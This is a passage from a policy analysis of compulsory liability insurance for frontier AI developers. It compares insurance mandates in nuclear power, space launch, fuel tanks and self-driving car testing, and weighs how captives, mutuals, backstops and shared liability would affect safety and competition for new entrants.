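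The 2009 working paper, also by Yin, Kunreuther and White, attributes the fall to financial incentives that insurers gave owners to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. In Shavell's terms, a tank is a safety device rather than a behaviour, and insurers could offer these incentives because a tank's age and construction are easy to check and are good predictors of whether it will leak.

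Some owners who closed a tank rather than replace it presumably stopped selling fuel, but the published summaries give no figures for businesses that closed or opened. The comparison is also between two ways of meeting the same requirement, so it cannot show how the requirement itself affected small stations. It still suggests that a public fund charging every AI developer the same rate would lose much of the benefit of insurance, even if it burdened entrants less.

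A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), argues that fines after a leak do little to deter small firms that can declare bankruptcy, and that firms also ignore rules telling them to manage their risks well. Insurance can work where fines and rules fail because the owner of a dangerous tank pays a higher premium every year, whether or not the tank leaks.

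Like Texas wells, tanks are numerous, separate and cheap to clean up. A hundred insured tanks will produce a fairly steady number of leaks, so an insurer soon learns if its prices are wrong.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely in the size and rarity of its worst accidents. In the 1950s, American insurers would offer only $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and companies were reluctant to build one while an accident could cost them far more. To bring companies into the industry, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with government cover and a cap on liability. Operators of large reactors had to buy the $60 million of cover, the government promised to pay the next $500 million, and liability stopped at the total of $560 million.

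Congress later moved the second layer from taxpayers to reactor owners. The owner of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors must pay up to about $158 million per reactor afterwards, a charge called a retrospective premium. With roughly 95 reactors, these premiums could raise about $15 billion. Owners pay no more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Owners are not liable for costs beyond the insurance and premiums, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate any remaining victims.

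The requirements depend on the reactor rather than on its owner's wealth:

| Type of reactor | Liability insurance required | Retrospective premium |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor of at least 100 megawatts (electric) | $500 million per site | Up to about $158 million per reactor |
| Smaller power reactor | $4.5 million to $74 million, depending on its power and the population nearby | None |
| Very small research reactor (up to 10 kilowatts of heat) | $1 million | None |

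For the smaller reactors, the government still provides an indemnity of up to $500 million. In 2005 Congress also allowed reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts on the same site to count as one if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner of six 200-megawatt reactors would therefore owe one retrospective premium of $158 million after an accident at a rival's plant, instead of six totalling $948 million.

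These rules spare small reactors because a small reactor contains less radioactive material and so can do less damage. A small utility that owns one large reactor gets no relief. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a requirement based on what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it. Such a requirement would spare an entrant only while its models were weaker than the leaders'.

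The primary layer is also cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has put the average premium for a site with one reactor at around $1 million a year, or about 0.2% of the limit, while Trout expects 6% to 10% for frontier AI. There is no good evidence that the premium kept any company out. A new reactor costs billions of dollars to build, and companies that have abandoned reactor projects have usually blamed construction costs, delays and cheap natural gas. The scheme as a whole probably encouraged entry, because the liability cap and the early government indemnity made reactors more attractive to build.

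American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association, provides the primary layer. Many insurers share the risk, which none would want to carry alone. The association's engineers visit the plants and recommend changes, focusing particularly on radiation protection, monitoring of releases and the records an operator would need if someone sued. The association adjusts each plant's premium based on their findings. It also sets aside a large part of the premiums and, after about ten years, refunds whatever has not been spent on claims, so every operator gains if the whole industry stays safe.

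The operators own a separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their own losses, such as those from plant damage, decontamination and long shutdowns. Federal rules require about $1.06 billion of property cover so that an operator can afford to make a damaged reactor safe. After a large loss, the mutual can demand extra payments of up to ten times a member's annual premium. Members therefore have a strong reason to want one another inspected, and the mutual sends its own specialists to do it.

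American reactors have rarely harmed outsiders. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the primary layer, and nobody has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. It is hard to say how much of this record is due to insurers, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant, stations its own inspectors there and can order a shutdown. Its inspectors might catch a danger that insurers missed. An AI mandate without a comparable regulator would rely more on insurers to notice dangers than the nuclear scheme has.

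The retrospective layer also depends on having many contributors. Ninety-five reactors at $158 million each raise $15 billion, but six AI developers at the same rate would raise less than $1 billion. To raise $15 billion, each of the six would have to promise $2.5 billion, more than twelve times the $200 million annual budget of the entrant in the earlier examples. And if a flaw in shared software caused accidents at several developers at once, the companies due to pay for one accident would face claims of their own. Reactors also share designs and parts, but an accident at one does not directly damage another hundreds of miles away.

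### Rocket launches

The cases so far concern finished wells, tanks and power stations, but space launch companies have to insure their experiments too. Since 1988, federal law has required companies seeking a launch licence to insure against harm to outsiders or show that they could pay for it themselves.

The Federal Aviation Administration sets the required insurance separately for each kind of launch by calculating its "maximum probable loss". It models where the rocket might fail, where the pieces would land, and who and what is underneath. It then finds the size at which the chance of a loss to outsiders drops below one in ten million. The company must insure against losses up to that size, to a maximum of $500 million or whatever the world market offers at a reasonable cost. It must separately insure against damage to government property, to a maximum of $100 million.

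A small rocket flying over open ocean needs much less cover than a large one flying near towns. For licensed launches, Congress has repeatedly renewed a provision that lets the government pay claims above the insured amount, up to a further limit, if Congress provides the money. Since 2004, companies have been able to get an experimental permit to test reusable suborbital rockets. They must still insure those tests, but the government does not pay claims above the insured amount.

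New firms have succeeded under this system. SpaceX was four years old when it first tried to reach orbit in 2006. It failed three times before succeeding in 2008, and went on to dominate the industry. Rocket Lab, also once a small start-up, now launches regularly. Both companies survived, and nobody has counted those that gave up because they could not insure a test. Still, the two show that compulsory cover for test flights need not close an industry to newcomers.

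Harm to outsiders has been slight. When a SpaceX Starship broke up during a test in January 2025, debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, where the aviation agency confirmed minor damage to one vehicle. The government has not had to pay a claim under its promise. Insurance is unlikely to be the only reason, since the agency also decides whether a rocket may fly, and launch sites can destroy one that leaves its course.

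Space launch is a better comparison than oil wells because launch companies are as few as AI developers and their machines are as new. But its central calculation depends on physics. An engineer who knows a rocket's speed, fuel and position can predict where its wreckage will land, even if that rocket has never flown. Nobody can yet predict in a similar way where an escaped AI model might go. Even the yearly chance of a major AI accident is so uncertain that a regulator could not calculate the loss whose chance is one in ten million. The regulator could still set the required insurance separately for each activity, as in space launch, and require less for a weak model in a well-isolated network than for a powerful one with internet access.

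A rocket launch is also scheduled, and it endangers people on the ground for only minutes, but AI developers run tests continuously, and an escaped model could do harm for weeks before anyone noticed.

### Self-driving car tests

California's rule for testing self-driving cars is the simplest of these mandates. A manufacturer that wants to test on public roads must show that it could pay a $5 million judgment for injury, death or property damage. It can do so with insurance, a surety bond or proof that it has the money itself. The rule, which the state introduced with its first testing permits in 2014, applies even to companies that have not yet carried paying passengers.

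The amount is the same for Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, as for a start-up with two cars. A flat limit favours large firms, but this one is so low that it hardly matters. Even at the 8% rate used for frontier AI in the earlier examples, $5 million of cover would cost $400,000 a year, or 0.2% of a $200 million budget.

More than 60 companies held testing permits around 2020, so the $5 million requirement did not limit the field to a few rich firms. By 2025 the number had roughly halved. The companies that left had generally run out of money, merged or lost confidence that the technology would be profitable. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, two years later, although both businesses could afford the $5 million.

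The rule's weakness is that the required insurance can be too small to compensate victims fully. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Fortune later put the settlement at between $8 million and $12 million, which was more than the $5 million of cover the rule required. General Motors could pay the difference, but a start-up with few assets beyond its insurance might not have been able to.

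The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, not an insurer, took Cruise's cars off the road. It suspended the company's permits within weeks, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. The department could act quickly partly because companies testing self-driving cars must report collisions to it within ten days.

Car crashes are otherwise an easy risk to insure. They happen often, one seldom causes another, and insurers know what injuries cost from a century of claims involving human drivers. Faulty software could make a whole fleet repeat the same mistake, but a company can recall its cars, and each crash injures only the people nearby. Almost any new AI developer could afford to carry the same $5 million in cover. That would pay for a modest intrusion into one company's systems, but for very little of the damage from an accident on the scale that prompted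 proposals for a mandate.

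## Who would provide the insurance, and how the rules shift the advantage

California's $5 million requirement is so small that it hardly matters whether a company meets it with insurance, a bond or its own money. If the requirement were $2 billion, accepting a developer's own money would favour companies with billions in the bank, while requiring an outside insurer would give power to whoever controlled that insurer. The evidence on these choices is mostly reasoning about incentives, with some comparisons to industries that set up their own insurers.

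### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two ways of writing the law:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the very frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small product accidents | Named catastrophes only |
| Required limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
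| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for critical infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic failures of AI agents |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including captives that insure only their parent | Only highly rated insurers, and no pure captives |

He expects the broad version to do little for safety. Several insurers would compete for the business, and most would wait to learn from claims instead of paying to model catastrophes in advance. With cover spread over many small policies, they would have little reason to study any one customer. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. Insurers would also exclude catastrophes if they could. One insider thought that if the law forbade this, an insurer might at best set up a working group on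 catastrophes, and at worst assign them to someone already too busy.

Under the narrow version, an insurer could lose $2 billion on a single customer. Trout argues that an insurer facing a loss that large would have to invest in predicting and preventing accidents rather than wait for claims. He would also require insurers to hold a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, which grades insurers on their ability to pay, so that they would resist pressure from developers to charge too little.

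The two versions would burden an entrant at different times. Under the broader version, an entrant with an annual budget of $200 million would pay $8 million a year, or 4% of its budget, for $100 million of cover. This assumes the 8% rate used in earlier examples, which is probably too high for a policy full of exclusions. The narrow version would cost the same entrant nothing until it reached the frontier, and then $160 million a year.

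The narrow version would also leave most testing accidents uninsured. The Hugging Face attack involved stolen credentials and some private data, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. An insurer might have treated the attack as a warning and demanded changes at OpenAI, but it would not have owed Hugging Face anything.

### What captives would change

A captive insurer can satisfy a mandate without moving the risk to anyone else. Suppose an established firm gives its captive $2 billion of capital and pays it $100 million a year for a $2 billion policy. The premium stays inside the group unless there is an accident, and the captive would compensate the victims of a $2 billion accident with its parent's money. Victims can be more confident of payment than if the firm had set nothing aside, but no outsider has examined the firm's work.

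Large corporations have ordinary reasons to use captives and often meet other insurance mandates through them. Trout lists lower overheads, no outside insurer's markup, cover that fits the parent's needs, fewer duties to share information, and direct access to reinsurers. Google and Microsoft already have captives, so he expects the largest AI companies to use them if the law allows it.

He argues that smaller rivals would then go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums. An outside insurer would have fewer customers to share the cost of its specialists and less income to set against a large claim. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, a $2 billion claim would use up ten years of premiums. If the three largest left for captives, it would use up twenty-five years of premiums from the remaining two. The insurer might well charge those two more or stop selling cover.

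This argument is strongest when the required limit is large. Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for $100 million policies. They would have many other customers, so losing a few very large firms would matter less to them.

He also objects that a captive would do nothing about the race for market share or the shortage of shared safety research. It would be a weak check on its parent, too. An ordinary insurer worries that a poor financial rating will drive customers away, but a captive's only customer is its parent, so it would probably accept a downgrade if the parent wanted to take more risk.

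Captives do have one safety advantage, which is that the parent's own money stays fully at risk. Shavell's models suggest this is valuable when an outside insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes. Barring captives therefore improves safety only if the outside insurer is reasonably good at inspecting developers. A compromise would be to accept a captive that passed most of its risk to reinsurers. If it kept $500 million of a $2 billion policy, the reinsurers would have $1.5 billion at stake and would want to inspect the parent's test environments. But they might refuse to provide that much cover.

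A ban would need a careful definition, because an insurer owned by several developers is also a kind of captive. Trout and colleagues call their proposed industry mutual a "group captive". An insurer owned 95% by one firm and 5% by a small partner would in practice be a pure captive. The law could limit each member to 25% of the votes and the capital, but the insurer would then need at least four members, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

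### The case for a single insurer

If the law requires $2 billion of cover and bars pure captives, but no insurer is willing to sell it, someone has to create an insurer. Trout proposes that governments encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If developers didn't, the government could force insurers to form a joint underwriting association like American Nuclear Insurers. He expects the association to charge substantially more than a mutual would, partly because a mutual returns its surplus to its members. He writes that either one would almost certainly have a monopoly.

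Trout thinks a monopoly would be good for safety, because when insurers compete, some of the savings from one insurer's prevention and research go to its rivals, whereas a single insurer would keep them. He compares this with fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood has more reason to pay for it.

Some empirical evidence supports this. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as showing that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. He also cites kidnap insurance, where scholars credit the small number of insurers with helping to stop cover from encouraging more kidnappings. If one insurer paid large ransoms quickly, criminals would expect the same from the others, and a small group of insurers can more easily agree not to do so. Neither market closely resembles frontier AI or shows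 how a monopoly insurer affects competition among its customers.

The case for a mutual rests on a longer list of examples. Trout writes that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as private regulators involve mutuals. Members understand each other's work, so they are harder to deceive, and each has a reason to press the others to be careful. Frontier developers could also lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies have done, which would ease insurers' shortage of AI expertise. But researchers chose these examples because accidents fell or losses stayed under control, so a mutual that also kept newcomers out would still count as a success.

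Trout gives a caveat about negligence, under which courts tend to compare a defendant's care with usual practice in its industry. Suppose an entrant invents a way to contain test models that halves the number of escapes. If the method became standard, developers without it would look careless, and their insurer would pay more of their victims. A monopoly insurer might therefore discourage the entrant from promoting its invention. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for escapes however careful the developer had been, so it would want the method to spread.

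He adds that the insurer's actual behaviour would also depend on other factors, such as how high the total risk was and how predictably it changed. Still, the liability rule could affect competition as well as safety, since an entrant may rely on a safer method to win customers.

Under Weil's plan, several insurers would compete to cover developers. This would give entrants some protection, because one turned away by an insurer could try another. But each insurer would gain less from investing in prevention, and a careless developer could look for a lenient insurer. Competition would not help anyone if no insurer offered the required coverage limit.

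In 2024, Trout suggested that a mutual could limit a monopoly insurer's power. He noted that the nuclear operators' mutual competes with the insurers' joint association for some kinds of cover. In his later design, the mutual would itself be the monopoly, which would remove that limit.

### Who would decide which developers get in

A mutual's members would normally choose its board, and the board would decide whom to admit, what safety conditions to set and how much to charge. Trout considers mutuals independent enough to restrain their members because no single member controls the board. But several established firms could share an interest in keeping a newcomer out, even if none of them controls the board alone.

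Suppose five established firms found a mutual insurer. Each pays $160 million a year in premiums and contributes $400 million of capital, so that the mutual can pay one $2 billion claim. An entrant whose smaller operations need less cover would pay $16 million a year. It would have no vote on its own admission. Once admitted, it would have 2% of the votes if votes were proportional to premiums, or 17% if each member had one vote. Neither share would let it block a rule that the other five wanted.

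The capital contribution could be a larger obstacle than the premium. If every new member had to contribute $400 million, the entrant would need its entire budget for two years. If contributions were proportional to premiums, it would need $40 million. A newcomer could fairly be asked to pay something, since the founders' money would back its policy from the first day, but that doesn't determine whether the right amount is $40 million or $400 million.

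Safety conditions raise the same difficulty. A rule that every member must keep three years of incident logs would help the mutual assess risk, but it would exclude any developer less than three years old. A rule requiring a particular kind of containment software might protect the public, or it might only benefit members that already used it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that mutuals could have tiers, with basic cover for firms that meet minimum standards and further layers for those that do more. Entrants could then join with basic cover, but this would not be enough if the law required the full amount before a large training run.

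The board would also have wide discretion over premiums, because the frontier industry's short record supports estimates of accident risk that differ by a factor of six. The board could base an entrant's premium on the highest estimate and honestly defend that choice as prudent.

The mutual's members would have some reasons to let newcomers in. Newcomers' premiums would help pay for the mutual's staff, and an uninsured newcomer's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. The second reason would be much weaker under a mandate, because a developer without insurance could not legally do frontier work. So refusing to cover a newcomer would remove both a competitor and a possible source of accidents.

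A joint underwriting association would have less reason than a mutual to refuse new developers, because the insurers running it would not compete with them and would earn a premium from each one. Insurance regulators must also approve an association, and they could require it to cover any developer that meets published standards. An entrant that could not join the mutual would not benefit from its lower premiums, so it might prefer the association, which Trout regards as second best.

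Trout acknowledges that badly designed mandates could create "a larger moat for well-resourced firms". To prevent this, he relies mainly on the ban on pure captives and on his view that a mutual could not exclude developers arbitrarily. Although the ban stops the largest firms from leaving the common insurer, they could still control it.

### What members could learn about rivals

To set prices properly, an insurer would need information about an entrant that the entrant's competitors would also want. This might include how much computing power the entrant planned to use, when its next large training run would start, how its unreleased models scored on tests, and where its safeguards had failed. Under Weil's plan, a new frontier training run would trigger a fresh assessment, so if the insurer were a mutual owned by developers, its staff would learn of the run before the public did.

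Lending engineers would increase the risk. An engineer from an established firm who spent six months inspecting an entrant's systems would find it hard to forget what they had seen. Nuclear operators had less to fear from such arrangements, because many sold electricity in separate regions and bought reactors from the same few manufacturers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

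The mutual could reduce this problem by using permanent staff for underwriting, withholding individual members' files from the board and assigning borrowed engineers only to general research. But each precaution would weaken the expertise and peer pressure that make a mutual attractive. For example, members that saw only industry-wide averages could not tell which of them was careless.

### Limits in insurance and competition law

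American insurers have unusual freedom to cooperate. Trout writes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which leaves most insurance regulation to the states, already shields them from much of federal antitrust law. The Act does not protect overt boycotts, so he concludes that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude an AI company.

That is some protection, but an entrant might find it hard to use. A mutual accused of an arbitrary refusal could almost always cite a safety reason. Instead of refusing, it could also quote a premium that the entrant could not pay. Even an entrant with a good case might wait years for a court ruling, and it could not legally train a frontier model in the meantime.

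A mutual that sets a price for risk is easier to defend under antitrust law than one whose members agree on when to train models or which techniques to use. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would plausibly survive an ordinary antitrust challenge, in which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove any doubt, he suggests writing an explicit antitrust exemption into the law. This would make cooperation legally safer for established firms, but a broad exemption could take away an entrant's best legal means of challenging them.

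US antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into collaborations among competitors on 23 February 2026. In its response, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that collaboration in AI can promote competition. It proposed judging each collaboration by whether it is likely to harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding others or suppressing innovation. A mutual for AI developers would be hard to judge by this test, because supporters of insurance want it to slow dangerous training, which would restrict output. An agency would have to decide whether the mutual had discouraged a training run because the run was dangerous or because it threatened members' profits.

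Insurance regulators could supervise the mutual more directly. Weil notes that insurers already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators, and in 2024 Trout listed regulating premiums as one way to address a monopoly. But captives generally have to file less, so a mutual that legally counted as a group captive might avoid some of this scrutiny unless the mandate said otherwise.

A regulator could not know the correct premium for a testing catastrophe, but it could compare what members pay. If an entrant's premium per unit of computing power were twice an established firm's, the regulator could ask for evidence for the difference. It could also require published admission standards, board seats for people with no ties to developers, and a quick appeal for any company refused cover. This supervision would take some AI expertise, though less than judging from scratch whether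 each model is safe.

The mutual might also try to influence the law. Trout considers the worry that insurers would lobby against wider liability, and cites a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. The study is only mildly reassuring, because those insurers had customers throughout the economy, while a mutual owned by the leading AI developers would represent a much narrower interest.

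### Smaller limits and shared records

One way to help entrants is to require less cover from developers that do less. Trout suggests this if the mandate applies to smaller companies. Suppose the law requires $100 million of cover for each large training run in a year. An established firm that does twenty runs needs $2 billion of cover and pays $160 million at the 8% rate, or 0.8% of its $20 billion budget. An entrant that does two runs needs $200 million of cover and pays $16 million, or 8% of its budget. That is still ten times the established firm's share, but the premium for a flat $2 billion of cover would take 80% of the entrant's budget.

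A smaller limit would leave less money for victims. It would also weaken inspection, because an insurer with $200 million at risk has less reason to be thorough than one with $2 billion. Counting training runs could lead developers to combine several small runs into one large one, so computing power would probably be a better measure.

Pooling incident records would also help entrants, by making it easier for a second insurer to offer them a price. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, alongside a voluntary database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that would remove companies' names. They compare the database with the system NASA runs for reports of aviation safety problems. CSIS gives loss data priority among its four recommendations because the other three depend on it.

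Removing developers' names from reports would do little to hide their identities because the industry has so few firms. Anyone could have identified OpenAI from an anonymous report that a thousand agents had attacked a large host of AI models. Developers that expect to be recognised may report fewer near misses to a voluntary database, which makes mandatory reporting more important.

Trout and colleagues also suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. No private evaluator could produce these scores. An entrant would benefit if all insurers could see them, but if only the established firms' mutual could, they would add to the mutual's advantage.

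### Public insurers and backstops

The law could require a public insurer to cover every developer on the same terms, which would solve the problem of admission. But such funds, like the state funds for leaking fuel tanks, often charge everyone the same rate. Trout gives the example of the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. In his view, a fund of this kind causes the worst moral hazard and has no effect on safety, so it makes sense only alongside strict regulation. For AI, a fund financed by a tax on computing power could at least ensure that victims were compensated and every entrant had cover.

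Another option is a public backstop, in which private insurers sell the policies and the government pays part of the largest losses. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, for example, the US government shares the cost of extreme losses, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Weil suggests the Act as a model for AI and notes that Congress could set a different cap.

A government backstop lowers premiums, but it also lowers the insurer's reward for preventing accidents. Suppose the government pays 80% of any loss above the first $500 million of a $2 billion policy. After a full loss, the insurer pays $800 million and the government pays $1.2 billion. If such a loss has a 1% chance each year, the backstop cuts the insurer's expected annual loss from $20 million to $8 million. Now suppose a safety measure costs $6 million a year and halves the chance of a loss. Without the backstop, it would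 save the insurer $10 million a year. With the backstop, it would save only $4 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear approach, in which private money pays first. The nuclear scheme earned the government a little money from operators' fees. A government could also ask for better security and more openness in return for its promise. However, government help with losses above $2 billion would not make it easier for an entrant to buy cover below that level.

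Two other proposals would also have the government back the private market. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop on the nuclear model but introduce it in stages. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring smaller losses, and federally backed reinsurance for the rarest disasters. The industry-run pool would again let established firms make rules for newcomers.

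Whether a backstop favours established firms also depends on what would happen without one. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse disaster relief or bailouts, and that major AI developers may be counting on this. An entrant is much less likely to be rescued, because few people would notice if it failed. If Trout is right, the largest firms already have a free, unwritten guarantee. An explicit backstop that charged each developer for its risk would make them pay for that guarantee, while a free backstop would preserve their advantage and add to the subsidy.

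The government would then have to price the same uncertain risk that troubles insurers. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help, though he says they need considerable work first.

### Making rivals pay for each other's accidents

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes shared residual liability, which would protect victims by making a developer's rivals, rather than taxpayers, cover its unpaid damages. Friedman explains that this could work alongside insurance, which would raise the amount of damage at which rivals had to start paying.

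The shared payments give each developer a reason to watch the others, but also a reason to want fewer competitors. Suppose an entrant has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage that it cannot pay for, and the formula assigns 60% of that to one established firm. The established firm would then pay $6 million a year on average. Helping the entrant halve the risk would save the firm $3 million a year. If the entrant left the industry, the firm would save the full $6 million and keep any customers the entrant would have won.

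The firm would want those customers under any rule. Shared liability gives it a more respectable reason to object to the entrant. It may also give the firm a way to act on that objection, since Friedman expects developers to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits. But he also expects them to share tools that keep models under control, because a safer rival would cost them less. Free access to these tools could save an entrant a lot of research.

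An entrant could also have to pay for an established firm's accident. If an established firm caused $50 billion of damage beyond what it could pay, an entrant with a 1% share would owe $500 million. That is two and a half times its annual budget, so it could go bankrupt over an accident it had no part in. A yearly cap on payments, like the one for nuclear operators, would prevent this, though victims might wait longer for their money. Leaving small developers out of the scheme would also protect them, but then nobody would guarantee their debts.

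The timing of the shared payments also matters. Friedman favours waiting until the responsible firm has used up everything it has, which he sees as the cleanest protection against moral hazard. But he also considers exceptions for a firm whose survival might benefit the public, such as one close to a major safety breakthrough. Established firms would find it easier to argue that they were too valuable to lose, and an entrant might then have to help rescue a much larger competitor that was still solvent. Friedman suggests treating early payments as loans to be repaid by the rescued firm.

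The scheme would also do little if courts seldom held developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Developers would then have little reason to worry about their rivals' unpaid judgments.

The table shows how each choice would affect competition and how it might weaken safety incentives. These are predictions based on the arguments above, since no AI mandate has tested them.

| Design choice | Whom it favours | What it costs in safety incentives |
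|---|---|---|
| Accept pure captives | Established firms with money to set aside | No independent inspection, though the parent's own money stays at risk |
| Flat $2 billion limit for all | Established firms | Little among insured developers, but it shuts out safe entrants along with dangerous ones |
| Limits scaled to activity | Entrants, compared with a flat limit | Insurers have less reason to inspect small developers |
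| Mutual that controls its own admissions | Founding members | Under negligence, it may resist safer methods that raise the standard of care |
| Joint underwriting association open to all qualified developers | Entrants that a mutual might refuse, if they can afford the premium | Probably less investment in prevention than a mutual would make |
| Several competing insurers | Entrants, if enough cover exists | Each insurer gains less from prevention, and developers can seek a lenient one |
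| Shared incident records | Entrants and new insurers | Developers may report fewer near misses if reporting is voluntary |
| Public insurer with a uniform charge | Entrants | Careful developers get no reward |
| Free public backstop | Every developer that needs the cover, with the largest subsidy going to the largest risks | Insurers save less by preventing large losses |
| Public backstop with risk-based fees | Entrants, if established firms now rely on an unwritten guarantee | Less than a free backstop, if the government can judge the risk |
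| Shared residual liability | Entrants when they cause the accident, and established firms if they control the safety rules | The firm at fault has less to lose if rivals pay before its own money runs out |
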